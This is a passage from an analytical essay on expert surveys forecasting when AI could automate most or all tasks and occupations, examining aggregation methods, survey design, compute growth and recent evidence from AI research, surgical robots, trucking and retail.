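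If the fixed-years form roughly doubles every wait, it also roughly doubles the gap between two waits, so it can push the HLMI and FAOL dates further apart even though both waits grow by the same factor. Doubling a 17-year wait for HLMI adds 17 years, while doubling a 70-year wait for FAOL adds 70.

### Respondents who answered "never"

In 2022, Grace and colleagues coded answers of "never" as the largest number of years that any other respondent gave, instead of the 100,000,000 years they used in 2023. They state that the choice of value has little effect on their results.

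A small example shows why. Suppose three respondents have exponential curves, which are gamma curves with a shape of 1. One has a 50% year 20 years away, one has a 50% year 60 years away, and one says "never". The averaged curve reaches 50% when

$$\frac{1}{3}\left[\left(1 - 2^{-t/20}\right) + \left(1 - 2^{-t/60}\right) + 0\right] = \frac{1}{2},$$

which happens after about 74 years, although the median respondent said 60. If the analysts code "never" as 10,000 years instead of 100,000,000, the result changes by less than a year, because the third curve is practically zero for the whole century either way. The code would matter only if it were fairly small. With 1,000 years, the average would reach 50% after about 68.

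So the exact number used to code "never" hardly matters, but how many people give that answer can matter a great deal. They are a third of the group in this example, but were very few in the actual survey. The average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, so if each "never" counted as 100,000,000, at most about 0.8% of those who answered in this form can have said it, or around three people. That is enough to move the 50% year by perhaps a year.

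People who answered the fixed-years form could not answer "never", but they could give 0% for every horizon. At least 15% of them gave FAOL a 0% chance even within 50 years. Three zeros don't determine when a fitted curve should rise. A curve that reaches 50% in 150 years fits them as well as one that takes 10,000, so which curve is used depends on the fitting program.

These respondents make up at least 7% of everyone who estimated when FAOL would happen. If their curves are still near zero in 2116, the average for everyone else is about 54% by then. In Adamczewski's rerun, the FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 20% and 50%, so without these people the date would be at least eight years earlier. Leaving them out would be wrong, since some may really believe that certain jobs will never be automatable, but including them makes the date depend partly on curves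 that their answers barely constrain.

### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging the curves does not always make a forecast later. If the third person in the example had said 180 years instead of "never", the averaged curve would reach 50% after about 54 years, slightly earlier than the median answer of 60. The average is late only when the curves of a large group stay near zero for a long time.

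Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' fitted FAOL curves give for various years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority are very low and a minority are high. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities cluster near zero and near certainty. An aggregate forecast of 50% in that period therefore means that about half of the curves have risen and half haven't, not that the typical respondent thinks the odds are even. The HLMI answers never split this sharply.

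Some of this apparent disagreement may come from the two answer forms. Someone who gave the median fixed-probabilities answers would reach a probability of about 60% by 2100, while the curve fitted above to the median fixed-years answers would reach about 20%. Adamczewski acknowledges that opinions look more spread out because the answers depend so much on how AI Impacts asked the question.

The disagreement also makes the FAOL curve very flat, so small changes in the average probability move its 50% year a long way:

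| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The HLMI curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50%, and the FAOL curve takes 59. Raising the probabilities by five percentage points would therefore bring the HLMI date forward by less than three years, but the FAOL date by about ten. This may be one reason the FAOL date has moved so much more between surveys.

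The choice of software also seems to affect the results. Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116, while the HLMI date stays the same. He says AI Impacts plans to use his code for later surveys. If it used his code for the 2024 survey, the change could account for up to six of the 18 years by which the FAOL date moved earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

To see the effect of averaging, Adamczewski also took the median of the curves in each year, which doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are. For FAOL, the median starts below the average and is above it by 2200, but the two cross near 50%. He reports that his preferred method, which combines medians with flexible curves, gives 50% years for HLMI and FAOL very similar to the published ones. So averaging explains the 80% year of 2843 but little of the 69-year gap.

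Other ways of averaging could make FAOL later still. An ordinary average hardly distinguishes a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Averaged with a 10% forecast, they give 5.5% and 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%, so it gives more weight to very confident sceptics. Adamczewski could not use it without first adjusting the data, because many fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a single one can determine the result.

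### One forecast from both questions

The pooled forecast in the table treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event. Adamczewski combined the curves for both questions, drew repeatedly from the smaller FAOL group so that each question had equal weight, and took the median. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The 80% year is earlier than it is for either question with averaged curves. Pooling the two groups alone would give a year between theirs, so the change must come mainly from the switch to medians. Adamczewski describes his confidence that medians are an improvement as "very low" and his confidence in pooling as moderate.

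His main argument for pooling is that readers will remember only one number. He checked the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, and seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both. A single combined date would make it harder to pick whichever forecast suits an argument.

The pooled date of 2073 is still a poor guide to when the last jobs will be automated, and it may be a year that hardly anyone in either group believes is right. If respondents misunderstood one of the questions, pooling combines a mistaken date with a sound one. If they understood both and meant their answers, pooling hides the disagreement that needs explaining.

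### The gap before any calculation

The fixed-probabilities form makes it possible to compare HLMI and FAOL without fitted curves or averages, because respondents wrote down the years themselves. The table uses Adamczewski's figures for an early answer (the 15th percentile, with about 15% of answers earlier), the median and a late answer (the 85th percentile), all in years from 2023:

| Chance | HLMI: early | HLMI: median | HLMI: late | FAOL: early | FAOL: median | FAOL: late |
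|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 100 | 500 |

The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, a gap of 50 years. The published gap is 69 years, so the fixed-years form, the curve fitting and the averaging together account for roughly 20 of those years. This estimate is rough because it compares medians with averaged curves, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the answers themselves. The fixed-years answers also differ at the horizons the two questions share. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance.

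In the raw answers, the gap between the medians is 35 years at 10% and 50 years at both 50% and 90%. This looks more like a delay of several decades between the two events than a tripling or quadrupling of the HLMI wait, which the averaged curves suggested. One would expect such a delay if respondents thought a few jobs would take much longer than the rest. The averaged curves hide this pattern because their 10% years depend mostly on the people who expect the fastest progress. However, the medians come from different people, and many respondents probably chose round numbers such as 50 and 100, so the nearly constant gap could be partly a coincidence.

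The gap also appears among respondents who expect rapid progress, so a few extreme pessimists can't explain it either. Even the early answers put a 50% chance of automating all occupations (FAOL) 20 years away, nearly three times as far as the seven years for all tasks (HLMI).

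## Surveys that separate most tasks from nearly all tasks

The questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ in several ways, so the gap between their predicted dates isn't enough to show that respondents expect some work to be much harder to automate than the rest. Asking the same people about two shares of work, and changing only the percentage, gives better evidence.

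### Dates for 90% and 99% of tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe a survey of this kind in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and at HLAI, a smaller meeting in Prague on human-level AI. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. This 40% response rate is well above the 10% and 15% in the last two rounds of the ESPAI, but it doesn't count people who refused at the conferences.

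The researchers defined human tasks as all the tasks people currently do for pay. They distinguished these from jobs, since AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. A task counted once AI systems could do it at least as well as a typical person, whatever the cost.

Respondents first estimated the share of tasks that AI could do, with median answers of 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% five years later and 60% ten years later. They were then given fixed probabilities and asked for the year by which each of five scenarios would be that likely to have happened. Three scenarios allowed separate systems to do the tasks between them, while the other two required a single broadly capable system to do them all.

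| What AI can do | Years to a 10% chance (median) | Years to a 50% chance (median) | Years to a 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent therefore gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. The abstract of the journal version, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), also gives 25 and 50 years for these forecasts. But it gives 15 years for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks, while the preprint gives 25, so the early end of that forecast is uncertain.

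These answers imply that progress will slow sharply near the end. Respondents expected the share of tasks that AI can do to grow by four percentage points a year between the fifth and tenth years. At that pace, AI would reach 90% after 17 or 18 years and 99% just over two years later, but respondents expected the move from 90% to 99% to take 25 years.

Fifteen respondents gave a figure of more than 5,000 years for the 99% scenarios, which the researchers took to mean "never", but only six of them did so for 90% of tasks with separate systems. The other nine, about 5% of the sample, apparently thought that machines would eventually do 90% of paid tasks but never 99%. The researchers seem to have left the "never" answers out of the medians. If so, the true gap between 90% and 99% is probably somewhat longer than 25 years, because they excluded more of these answers from the 99% scenario.

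The average waits are much closer together, at 65 years for 90% of tasks and 78 years for 99%, but a few extreme answers dominate them. On these averages, a single system that can do 90% of tasks would arrive before a group of separate systems that can do them between them, which makes no sense.

Prague conference attendees expected all the scenarios sooner. Adjusted for role, region and gender, their expected waits for both 90% and 99% of tasks were roughly half as long as those of the Stockholm attendees. So they also expected going from 90% to 99% to take about as long as reaching 90%.

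### What asking about two shares leaves open

This survey's two questions differ only in the percentage of tasks, so it avoids most of the possible causes of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The same people gave both dates, using the same definition of a task and the same answer form. Both questions were about tasks, so respondents did not have to picture an occupation or name one likely to last, and the word "occupation" can't explain the 25-year delay between the answers.

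The survey also roughly tests the idea that jobs will be automated late because many separate skills must be combined in one worker. Requiring a single system instead of several added 7.5 years to the forecast for 90% of tasks but did not change the median for 99%. When the researchers combined fitted curves instead of taking the raw median, the requirement added about six years at 99%. A system with many skills may still be unable to hold a job, but these respondents did not expect combining skills to take many decades.

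The order of the questions may have affected the answers. Respondents estimated when 50% of tasks would be automated, then 90%, then 99%, on successive pages. They may have anchored on their date for 90% and put 99% too close to it. But seeing the percentage rise on each page may also have suggested that each date should be clearly later than the last, which would make the gap too large. The published results don't show which effect was stronger. Researchers could find out by reversing the order for half of the respondents, or by asking separate groups about 90% and 99%.

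The medians are also suspiciously round. Someone who thinks 99% will take much longer than 25 years is likely to write 50, whether they have 40 or 70 in mind. The survey is therefore weaker evidence for a 25-year gap than for researchers' expectation that the last tasks will take much longer to automate.

Even a precise date for when machines could do 99% of tasks would not show which jobs will be automated last. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, each with ten tasks that no other job shares. When machines can do 90% of the tasks, 100 tasks remain. If those tasks make up ten whole jobs, the other 90 jobs are fully automatable, but if each job contains one of them, none are. At 99%, ten tasks remain, and between 90 and 99 jobs are fully automatable. Real jobs share many tasks, so a single remaining task, such as judging whether a client has understood the advice, could keep many jobs from being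 fully automated.

The researchers also did not ask about the last 1% of tasks. The predicted wait doubled from 25 to 50 years as the remaining share fell from 10% to 1%. If the next tenfold reduction also doubled the wait, machines would be able to do 99.9% of tasks after 100 years. If it added another 25 years instead, they would reach that level after 75. Both patterns fit the answers equally well, so the survey can't show when the final tasks, and the jobs that contain them, would become automatable.

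### Why comparisons between surveys are weaker

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also set a threshold below 100%. In late 2019 they surveyed authors from ICML and NeurIPS, and 289 of them estimated when machines would collectively be able to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that are economically relevant better than the median person paid to do each task. Respondents were asked to consider the tasks in O*NET, except any that law or culture reserves for people. The forecast was a 50% chance by 2060.

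This date is 17 years later than the 2043 date for 90% of tasks, although the two surveys took place about a year apart and asked about nearly the same share of tasks. The gap between two surveys on nearly the same threshold can therefore be almost as large as the gap between 90% and 99% within a single survey.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the answer form. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities form, while Zhang and colleagues used both forms and combined the results. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities form made waits 57% shorter, but they seem to have read a coefficient of −0.570 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. It actually means about 43% shorter. With that correction, their combined wait of 41 years corresponds to roughly 30 years in the fixed-probabilities form alone, not far from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 25. The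 Prague attendees in the earlier survey could account for some of the remaining difference.

Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. These people were asked the original HLMI question about "every task", and they forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2076. That is 16 years later than the date for more than 90% of tasks, and the gap seems to reflect the extra time needed to automate the hardest tasks.

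It is weak evidence for one, though. The same 49 people had answered 2062 in 2016, so their date for an unchanged question moved by 14 years in about three years, and even that shift was not statistically significant in such a small group. The questions also differ in more than the share of tasks, since only the HLMI question has a condition on cost and an assumption about science.

The lower threshold did not produce an earlier date, however, when the 2019 survey is compared with the full 2016 sample. By the same calculation, the 2016 respondents gave 2058 for every task, and the 2019 respondents gave 2060 for more than 90% of tasks. Researchers may have become more pessimistic between the surveys, as the 49 seemed to, or people may pay little attention to the exact share unless they see two shares side by side.

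The ESPAI gives some reason to suspect inattention. Here are the median answers in the fixed-probabilities form from the 2018 survey, next to those from the 2023 ESPAI:

| What machines can do | Survey year | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2023 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks | 2018 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% of tasks | 2018 | 25 | 50 | 99 |
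| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2023 | 40 | 70 | 100 |

The dates respondents gave for "every task" are close to those for 90% of tasks, though they should be later than those for 99% if respondents took "every task" literally. This fits the suspicion that many people read the HLMI definition loosely and leave out the hardest tasks. The dates for every occupation are later than those for 99% of tasks, as they would be if respondents had the hardest tasks in mind.

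This comparison is less certain because the surveys were five years apart, and language models led many researchers to expect faster progress in that time. But in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the ESPAI forecast for every task was already 29 years when the question was asked in the same form. That is also much closer to the forecast for 90% of tasks than to the 50-year forecast for 99%.

Another result from 2019 suggests that people do not derive their dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from their dates for particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a respondent's HLMI date and the same person's dates for milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Respondents also dated 13 of 18 milestones earlier than the 2016 sample had, while the HLMI date hardly changed. They may have thought these milestones belonged to the easy part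 of the work and that progress on them revealed little about the rest. They may equally have based their HLMI dates on a general impression of how far away human-level AI is.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts from a wider range of fields. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy at its launch. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

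The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

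The definition is demanding because it covers every such occupation. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but could do only 80% of a mathematician's tasks would not qualify. The definition is also lenient, because it excludes physical work such as surgery and truck driving and requires AI to do only 90% of the tasks in each remaining job, so AGI could exist even if no occupation could be fully automated.

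The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and the year 2047.

The condition that AGI arrives before 2100 matters when comparing these dates with others. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. By the same rough calculation, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine two medians that may come from different people, but quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence.

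The question is also about what panelists will agree on, and they may recognise AGI only some time after it arrives, or never agree that it has. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a related problem with an earlier question to the same panel, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030. Readers could easily mistake the answers for the probability of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because it asks for a probability.

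The definitions and dates from the different surveys compare as follows:

| Survey | Share of tasks | Standard machines must meet | Limit on cost | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% | At least as good as a typical person | None | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% | At least as good as a typical person | None | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% | Better than the median paid worker | None | 2060 |
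| ESPAI, HLMI, 2023 | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |

Harder definitions do not always have later dates. HLMI covers the largest share of tasks and has the strictest limit on cost, yet its date is earlier than all the others except the 2018 survey's date for 90% of tasks. Differences in year, respondents and answer format could explain this, so the gaps between rows are not reliable measures of how much harder the remaining tasks are. Only the two rows from the 2018 survey come from the same people.

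The institute also asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Their answers could help explain the late dates, but the summary of the results does not list them. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, so slow progress with robot hands cannot delay AGI in this sense. High running costs could delay it, though the cost limit is looser than in the ESPAI. Regulation could too, because the definition requires a system to be commercially available and a government can keep one off the market. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, had to ignore legal barriers. A panelist could therefore name regulation as an obstacle without thinking that any work is technically hard to automate.

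The panel's experts expected much faster progress on software. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. That is 20 years before their date for AGI. Some of the gap presumably reflects occupations they consider harder than software, but the two questions differ too much to show how much longer the hardest occupations would take to automate.

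Such forecasts seem too slow in the short run. The institute's experts expected the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

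This is a reason to expect the easier tasks sooner than the panel did, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest ones. Machines could reach 90% of tasks ten years early and still take 25 years to get from there to 99%. Faster progress could also shorten both stages, especially if AI takes over much of the research. The errors of the past 18 months fit either possibility, because no one has yet seen how long the last few percent take.

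*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asks about particular occupations only as parts of larger scenarios. Economists and other groups estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. But each scenario also describes progress in science, creative work and robotics, so this figure is not a forecast for any single occupation.

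### Why years do not measure difficulty

The amount of AI progress made in a year depends on how fast the inputs to AI research grow. The 25 years between 90% and 99% of tasks, and the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, therefore don't directly measure how much harder the later tasks are to automate.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, is one such input. Suppose it grows fivefold every year. After $T$ years it has grown by a factor of $5^T$, which in factors of ten is

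$$\log_{10} 5^T = T \log_{10} 5 \approx 0.7\,T.$$

A gap of 25 years would then mean about 17 further factors of ten, and a gap of 69 years about 48. The second number is absurd as an estimate of what the last jobs require. If a training run used just one chip today and all the growth came from adding chips, it would need $10^{48}$ chips, or about one for every hundred of the roughly $10^{50}$ atoms in the Earth.

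Respondents who gave late dates must therefore expect compute growth to slow, or think that something other than compute is holding progress back. The amount of compute their dates imply depends almost entirely on when they expect the slowdown. The next table assumes that compute grows fivefold a year for a certain period and 25% a year after that. It shows the growth between years 25 and 50, the 2018 dates for 90% and 99% of tasks, and between years 24 and 93, the 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL.

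| How long fivefold growth lasts | Factors of ten between 90% and 99% of tasks | Factors of ten between HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 30 years | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Until the later date | 17.5 | 48.2 |

People with very different beliefs about difficulty can thus give the same dates, and people who agree about difficulty can give very different ones. Suppose two people both think that automating 99% of tasks will take a thousand times as much compute as automating 90%. One expects AI to reach 90% while compute is still growing fivefold a year, so getting to 99% takes a little over four more years. The other expects AI to reach 90% only after growth has fallen to 25% a year, so getting to 99% takes 31 more years. A long gap between someone's two dates may therefore mean only that they expect compute growth to have slowed by the time AI gets to the hard tasks.

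Unusually, the 2018 survey asked about compute as well as dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed respondents an OpenAI chart of the compute behind notable AI systems doubling every 3.5 months, and asked how likely the trend was to continue for five and ten years. The combined forecast was a better than 75% chance that it would last ten years. At that rate, compute grows almost elevenfold a year and about 20 billion-fold in a decade, though respondents may not have worked this out. Their compute forecasts stopped at ten years, although their median dates for 90% and 99% of tasks were 25 and 50 years away.

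The respondents also estimated how much faster AI research would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. About 51% thought the rate would at least double, so nearly half expected a smaller effect. Many evidently thought progress depended heavily on other things, such as new ideas. In that view, the years between AI being able to do 90% of tasks and 99% are mostly time for research, and converting those years into compute would not show how hard the remaining tasks are.

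## What has happened since in the four occupations

The three years since the 2023 survey give some idea of whether the four jobs are becoming automatable in the expected order, though it is too early to check forecasts for 2050. Respondents expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable first, at about 2035, followed by surgery and then AI research. AI research seems to have changed at least as much as surgery since the survey, despite its later forecast.

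### AI research inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, with AL3 meaning that Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

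Anthropic rated none of the work AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. This is the level that matters for the forecast, because the survey's definition only counts what unaided machines can do.

The zero may understate what Claude can do, because the index records how people at Anthropic work, which depends on what they allow as well as on what is feasible. A company worried about safety might keep supervising a system that no longer needed it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes that the figures would probably change if AI companies agreed to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has urged. Such an agreement would not make any existing model less capable.

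According to IT之家, Anthropic produced the ratings from about 15,000 tasks, which it collected from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted into 378 narrow categories. Claude researched how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Claude models were judging Claude's own contribution, which could have biased the ratings. The sample probably misses work that leaves no written record, such as talking a colleague out of a bad experiment, and some of that work may be especially hard to automate.

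In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of effort by AI agents for every day of human work. That figure includes time agents spend on dead ends. It shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, but not how many researchers they could replace.

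People also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents had completed successfully in the previous six months.

To meet the survey's definition, machines must also be cheaper than people. According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, and a researcher with that much AI may get far more done. Still, $1.75 million is more than most researchers earn in a year, so automated research won't necessarily be cheap just because it happens on a computer.

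At both companies, people still choose most of the problems. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write, though this measure understates how much planning they do, because a plan takes fewer words than a program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. New employees at Anthropic typically carry out tasks that others specify, while the most senior ones decide which problems are worth working on.

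Outsiders have little evidence for checking the companies' claims. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

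### An independent test of AI research

The most direct independent test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, a later Anthropic model. The agents could not look up the answers, because the papers were not online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for the chips to run experiments. For each paper, one of its original researchers then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

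Both authors rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. During the runs, the researchers intervened only to fix a software bug, give the agents an extra day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They started with hypotheses much like the original authors' but gave them up after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

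AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. The reviews could mean that AI will soon have the missing judgement, since developers might use a system that reliably recognises good research to train another to produce it. But both papers were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues admit, the agents' own reviewer may reject every paper regardless of quality.

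Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, so these failures do not seem unique to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

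The rejected papers are consistent with the companies' figures. Much of the work in an AI company may be improving a system on a known measure, which agents do well, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work depends on open-ended research. But the survey asked about the whole job of an AI researcher, which is not yet fully automatable if even a small part of it requires the judgement these agents lacked.

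### Surgery on organs and live animals

Surgical robots are common in hospitals, but they are tools for surgeons. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of operations in the United States use a robot and that a surgeon controls every movement it makes. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons were still in control in September 2026. Their wide use shows that hospitals will buy these robots, but it doesn't show that the robots could operate unaided.

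Headlines can obscure whether a robot was working on its own. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes operations that would count under the survey's definition only if nobody was steering the robots.

*SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025) describes the best-known recent demonstration of a robot performing surgery by itself, a gallbladder procedure at Johns Hopkins University. A planning system gives instructions in words, including corrections when something goes wrong, and a second system turns them into movements. The robot learned from captioned videos of surgeons working on pig cadavers. The team tested it on eight gallbladders outside a living body, and it succeeded every time. According to The Robot Report, the procedure lasted several minutes and involved 17 tasks, in which the robot had to find the right ducts and arteries, place clips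 on them and cut.

These 17 tasks are only part of a gallbladder operation, and a dead organ does not bleed or move as the patient breathes. It is also unclear how much people helped the robot. Kim and colleagues report that it worked "without human intervention", but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article about the work, mentions "only routine help from humans". Both could be true if the help did not involve steering the robot.

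Eight successes also cannot show that a robot is safer than a surgeon. If the robot fails with probability $p$ each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for eight trials gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31,$$

so a perfect record over eight trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the team would need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. If surgeons rarely fail at an operation, a robot needs a very long record before anyone can tell that it does better.

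Robots have also operated on live animals. New Atlas credits an earlier Johns Hopkins robot, STAR, with the first autonomous operation on a live animal, a keyhole procedure on a pig in 2022. STAR joined two ends of intestine using markers and movement plans that engineers had designed for the task. More recent robots learn from examples. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (January 2026) describes a robot that learned to grasp and stretch the bowel, then did so in live pigs next to an instrument under human control.

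Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, went further by having a learned system cut tissue. They put sensors on a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and used the recordings to train a system that controls two robot arms. When they tried it on four other rabbits, it removed the appendix in three, using an electric current to cut, and all the animals survived the following week. In the fourth, a safety control stopped one arm before the system could act, and the procedure had to be completed by hand.

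The surgeon still placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the system when to move to the next phase, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. The system controlled the arms for only 34, 17 and 15 seconds in the three successful operations. Yee and colleagues state that they do not claim full autonomy.

The researchers had meant the system to recognise the phases itself, but with the camera they used on the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Knowing which stage the operation has reached is fairly basic for a surgeon, and a change of camera was apparently enough to make the system fail at it. A robot that needs hundreds of demonstrations for one small procedure also seems unlikely to learn everything surgeons do any time soon. *SurgVIL* (2026), which tries to train robots on existing surgical videos, identifies collecting enough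 data as a central bottleneck for the field.

### Truck driving and retail sales

The evidence is harder to compare with the forecasts for the two jobs that respondents expected to be automated first, because driverless freight and online selling can advance without bringing the whole job closer to automation.

In the spring of 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver on the highway between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer back in the driver's seat, though the observer was not supposed to drive. This requirement restricts adoption, but the trip still counts as feasible under the survey's definition if the truck can complete it safely without an observer.

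But a highway in Texas is among the easier places to drive a truck. Truck drivers also work in snow, on narrow streets and at crowded loading docks, and many inspect their vehicle, secure the load and deal with breakdowns. Machines would have to do all of this before the occupation became fully automatable. One highway service is consistent with a date of 2035, but also with a much later one if some of these other tasks prove hard.

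Online shopping is a poor guide to whether machines can do a retail salesperson's job. Online shops do without salespeople mostly by changing how people buy things. Customers search and compare products themselves, and warehouse workers and drivers handle the goods. If shops close because people prefer to order online, there will be fewer salespeople even if no machine can do their work.

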